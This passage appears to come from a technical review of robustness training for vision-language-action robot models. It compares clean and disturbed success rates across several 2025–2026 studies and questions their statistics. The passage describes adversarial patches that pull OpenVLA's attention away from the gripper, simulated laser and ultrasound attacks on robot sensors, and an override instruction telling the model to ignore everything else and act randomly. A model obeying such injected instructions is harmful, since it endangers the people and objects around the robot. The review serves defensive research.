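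A tradeoff does appear when the action budget grows. Undisturbed success is 95.8% at a budget of 0.015, 95.5% at 0.03 and 93.9% at 0.06. At the same budgets, average success under the five action disturbances is 51.8%, 53.3% and 53.2%. Doubling the budget from 0.03 to 0.06 therefore lowers undisturbed success by another 1.6 points without raising average success under the disturbances.

Guo and colleagues also applied the method to OpenVLA, and its average success rate under the 17 disturbances rose from 34.4% to 47.6%. They don't report the model's success rate without disturbances.

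### A real arm with few demonstrations

On a real six-jointed arm, the team fine-tuned the models for four tasks with 25 demonstrations each. The disturbances included a neon light, stray objects, interference with the motor signals and spoken instructions in dialect. For one task, picking up a blue bowl from a blue plate, they repeated the experiment with more demonstrations. These are the success rates under disturbance:

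| Demonstrations | π0 | RobustVLA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5% | 92.5% | 55.0 points |
| 50 | 60.0% | 92.5% | 32.5 points |
| 100 | 65.0% | 95.0% | 30.0 points |

Each figure appears to come from 40 trials, ten for each kind of disturbance. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 25 to 100 gave π0 half the improvement that RobustVLA achieved with 25. Robust training is therefore most useful when demonstrations are scarce, although more data was not a full substitute for it.

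Every model succeeded in all undisturbed trials, so the arm showed no drop in success rate. But tasks this easy can't reveal a small drop. A model with a true success rate of 74% would still succeed in ten out of ten undisturbed trials about one time in twenty.

### Disturbed data first, clean data after

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, argue that training on clean and disturbed data together is a mistake. Clean data teach a model to use fine details, while disturbed data teach it to ignore details that may be corrupted. To measure the conflict, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on each kind of data and compared the directions:

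$$\cos(g_c,g_d)=\frac{g_c\cdot g_d}{\|g_c\|\,\|g_d\|}.$$

The cosine between the clean gradient $g_c$ and the disturbed gradient $g_d$ is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For OpenVLA before robust training, it was 0.092 with disturbed instructions, 0.511 with disturbed images and 0.082 with both.

These values show that clean and disturbed data change the weights in different but not opposing directions. A small training step that reduces the disturbed loss changes the clean loss in proportion to the cosine, so when the cosine is positive, the clean loss falls slightly too. Even 0.09 is far above the value of about 0.001 expected for unrelated directions in a network with a million weights. Joint training raised the cosine for instructions to 0.495, while STRONG-VLA reached only 0.409, so better alignment doesn't explain why STRONG-VLA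 did better.

STRONG-VLA trains in two stages:

1. For 50,000 steps, the model sees data with a growing share of disturbances, which also become more severe. Disturbed instructions come before disturbed images.
2. For another 8,000 steps, it sees only clean data, at a tenth of the learning rate.

The disturbances are chosen at random within a set severity, so training on them is data augmentation, as in ChromaGuard. Even the "adversarial" instructions are fixed phrases, such as a request to ignore everything else and act randomly.

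The table shows the success rate on LIBERO without disturbances and the percentage-point change under three kinds of disturbance. OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA.

| Model | Undisturbed, before | Undisturbed, after | Misleading commands | Image noise and colour changes | Text and image together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70.25% | 69.25% | +18.2 | +1.9 | +23.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.50% | 95.75% | +79.3 | +0.5 | +22.9 |
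| π0 | 89.75% | 92.50% | +38.3 | +1.0 | +42.9 |

Success rates in undisturbed trials changed by −1.00, −0.75 and +2.75 points. All the rates are multiples of 0.25, which suggests that each comes from 400 trials. The standard errors of these changes would then be about 3.2, 1.4 and 2.0 points, so none of the changes is clearly different from zero. The gain for π0 may also come from the additional training, since no version was trained for 58,000 more steps on clean data alone. Even after its gain, this π0 did worse than the ordinary π0 in the study by Guo and colleagues, which succeeded in 96.0% of undisturbed trials.

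Whether the training raises overall success depends heavily on the disturbance. If the measured 0.75-point loss for OpenVLA-OFT is accurate, the training helps overall once misleading commands appear in more than about 1% of runs, but for image noise and colour changes the threshold is 60%. Even after STRONG-VLA training, π0 failed most trials when the instruction followed a description of irrelevant objects, a kind of distraction left out of training. Its success rate in those trials rose from 3% to 23.25%.

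Xie and colleagues also compared the two-stage method with joint training on the same disturbances. These are OpenVLA's average success rates:

| Training | Text, seen in training | Text, new | Images, seen in training | Images, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 44.9% | 47.0% | 68.6% |
| Joint | 65.6% | 52.7% | 51.1% | 67.4% |
| Disturbed stage only | 60.3% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 64.8% |
| Both stages | 68.1% | 55.8% | 51.3% | 68.6% |

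According to the paper, the two-stage method performs better than joint training when there are no disturbances. This is the central argument for separating the stages, but the table has no undisturbed results to support it. The clean stage also improved success under every group of disturbances, which is surprising if clean and disturbed data conflict. Its lower learning rate may explain this, because networks often improve when training ends with smaller steps. Running the second stage on disturbed data at the same low rate would have tested this explanation.

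A direct comparison with RobustVLA is also unreliable. Xie and colleagues say they tested all methods on identical tasks, but their figures for ordinary π0, BYOVLA and RobustVLA exactly match those of Guo and colleagues. The π0 that Xie and colleagues used themselves started with a lower success rate without disturbances.

On a real arm, undisturbed success after the training fell from 8 to 6 out of 10 trials when placing a cube on a plate and stayed at 10 out of 10 when placing a carrot in a bowl. The drop on the cube task could easily be chance. Under five disturbances, success rose from 13 to 21 out of 50 trials on the cube task and from 18 to 45 out of 50 on the carrot task. If the measured cube rates are accurate, the training would raise overall success on that task only if disturbances affected more than 56% of runs. The carrot task improved under disturbances with no measured loss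 in undisturbed success.

### More variety or more data

*CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a VLA model with 2.4 billion weights and compares it with many others on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark. Adding randomised scenes to the clean training scenes improved performance even in clean scenes. All eight models with results for training with and without randomised scenes improved, by 4.3 to 29.1 percentage points. CogACT2 rose from 90.4% to 95.9% and π0.5 from 73.1% to 82.7%.

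Liang and colleagues' results do not show that randomisation itself improves ordinary performance, because the mixed setting also has more data. The clean setting has 50 demonstrations per task, and the mixed setting adds 500 randomised ones, for eleven times as much data. A fair test would compare the mixed set with 550 clean demonstrations, but their table has no such comparison.

The random-disturbance version of π0 comes closer to separating the two effects, because it was trained on altered versions of existing demonstrations instead of additional ones. Its undisturbed success fell by 1.2 points from 96.0%, but that starting point left little room to improve, so the two results don't show how much of the RoboTwin gain comes from extra data. They do suggest that a team that can easily generate new demonstrations in a simulator can vary the scenes and still expect better ordinary performance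 than from a small clean set.

### Defences against deliberate attacks

A deliberate attack is harsher than random noise or reworded instructions. In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested OpenVLA against printed patches computed to draw the model's attention away from the gripper and the target object. Their defence keeps a frozen copy of the original model, which sees clean images, and trains a second copy's visual encoder to produce similar features and attention from images with a patch. They then computed new patches against the defended encoder, a much harder test than a fixed list of disturbances.

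| Training | Failures, undisturbed | Failures, attention-drawing patch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.2% | 100.0% |
| Earlier adversarial fine-tuning | 26.5% | 96.6% |
| VLAGuard | 23.3% | 25.9% |

The earlier method is worthwhile against this patch only if attackers use the patch in at least about half of all runs. VLAGuard breaks even at close to 0.1% of runs. Its undisturbed result is almost too good, because the failure rate rose by exactly 0.1 points in each of the four groups of LIBERO tasks, while the standard errors range from 0.4 to 2.0 points. On a real arm, VLAGuard raised success under attack from 23.0% to 67.4%, but Yin and Zhang measured undisturbed success only for the undefended model.

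In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated the use of lasers, ultrasound and electromagnetic interference to attack a robot's sensors. Their defence trains on clean data first and then mixes in attacked data, the reverse of STRONG-VLA's order. They conclude that this training preserves performance on clean data.

Another approach is to detect attacks and leave the policy unchanged, so that any loss in ordinary operation would come from false alarms. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tests such a detector on OpenVLA and π0 in all four groups of LIBERO tasks. Deep kNN, an earlier detector used for comparison, recognised patch attacks well on π0 but much less well on OpenVLA.

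Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Adversarial-Robust Vision-Language-Action Model for Robotic Manipulation*, trained OpenVLA-OFT on random changes in colour, light and noise. They report a 21.7% smaller error in the predicted action, but they do not report task success or a separate result for undisturbed images, so the study gives no basis for judging the tradeoff.

### Why the losses are small

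Pretraining is an obvious possible explanation. VLA models learn from large collections of images and robot recordings before robustness training, which should ease the shortage of data that hurts smaller networks. Guo and colleagues also restrict how far the vision-language part of π0 can change during fine-tuning. But pretraining can't be sufficient, because SmolVLA was also pretrained and still lost the ability to tell a red ball from a blue one. RobustVLA avoids that particular harm because its colour changes don't alter hue.

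Both main methods also train for performance without disturbances. RobustVLA keeps the ordinary loss at every step, and STRONG-VLA finishes training on clean data. This probably helps undisturbed success, but neither study reports that figure for a version without it. VLAGuard does something similar by keeping the defended encoder's features close to the original model's.

The size of the disturbances also matters, as the results for different action budgets show. RobustVLA's result with its pixel budget is harder to explain, because training with the same budget of 8 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 9 points. RobustVLA may be much less robust to pixel attacks than the CIFAR-10 classifiers. Its camera tests use random noise, dead pixels, blur, colour changes, rotation and shifts, none of them optimised by an attacker to fool the network. A model can pass these tests without the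 kind of robustness that lowers clean accuracy in image classification.

Tests on LIBERO may also miss some losses, because the undisturbed trials closely resemble the training data. The adversarially trained driving networks also did well in familiar conditions but crashed in autumn. STRONG-VLA offers some evidence against a similar collapse in robot arms. Under flickering image noise, which was absent from training, average success changed by only +0.1, −0.6 and +1.4 points on the three models. However, this noise changes the scene much less than a new season or a new kitchen would.
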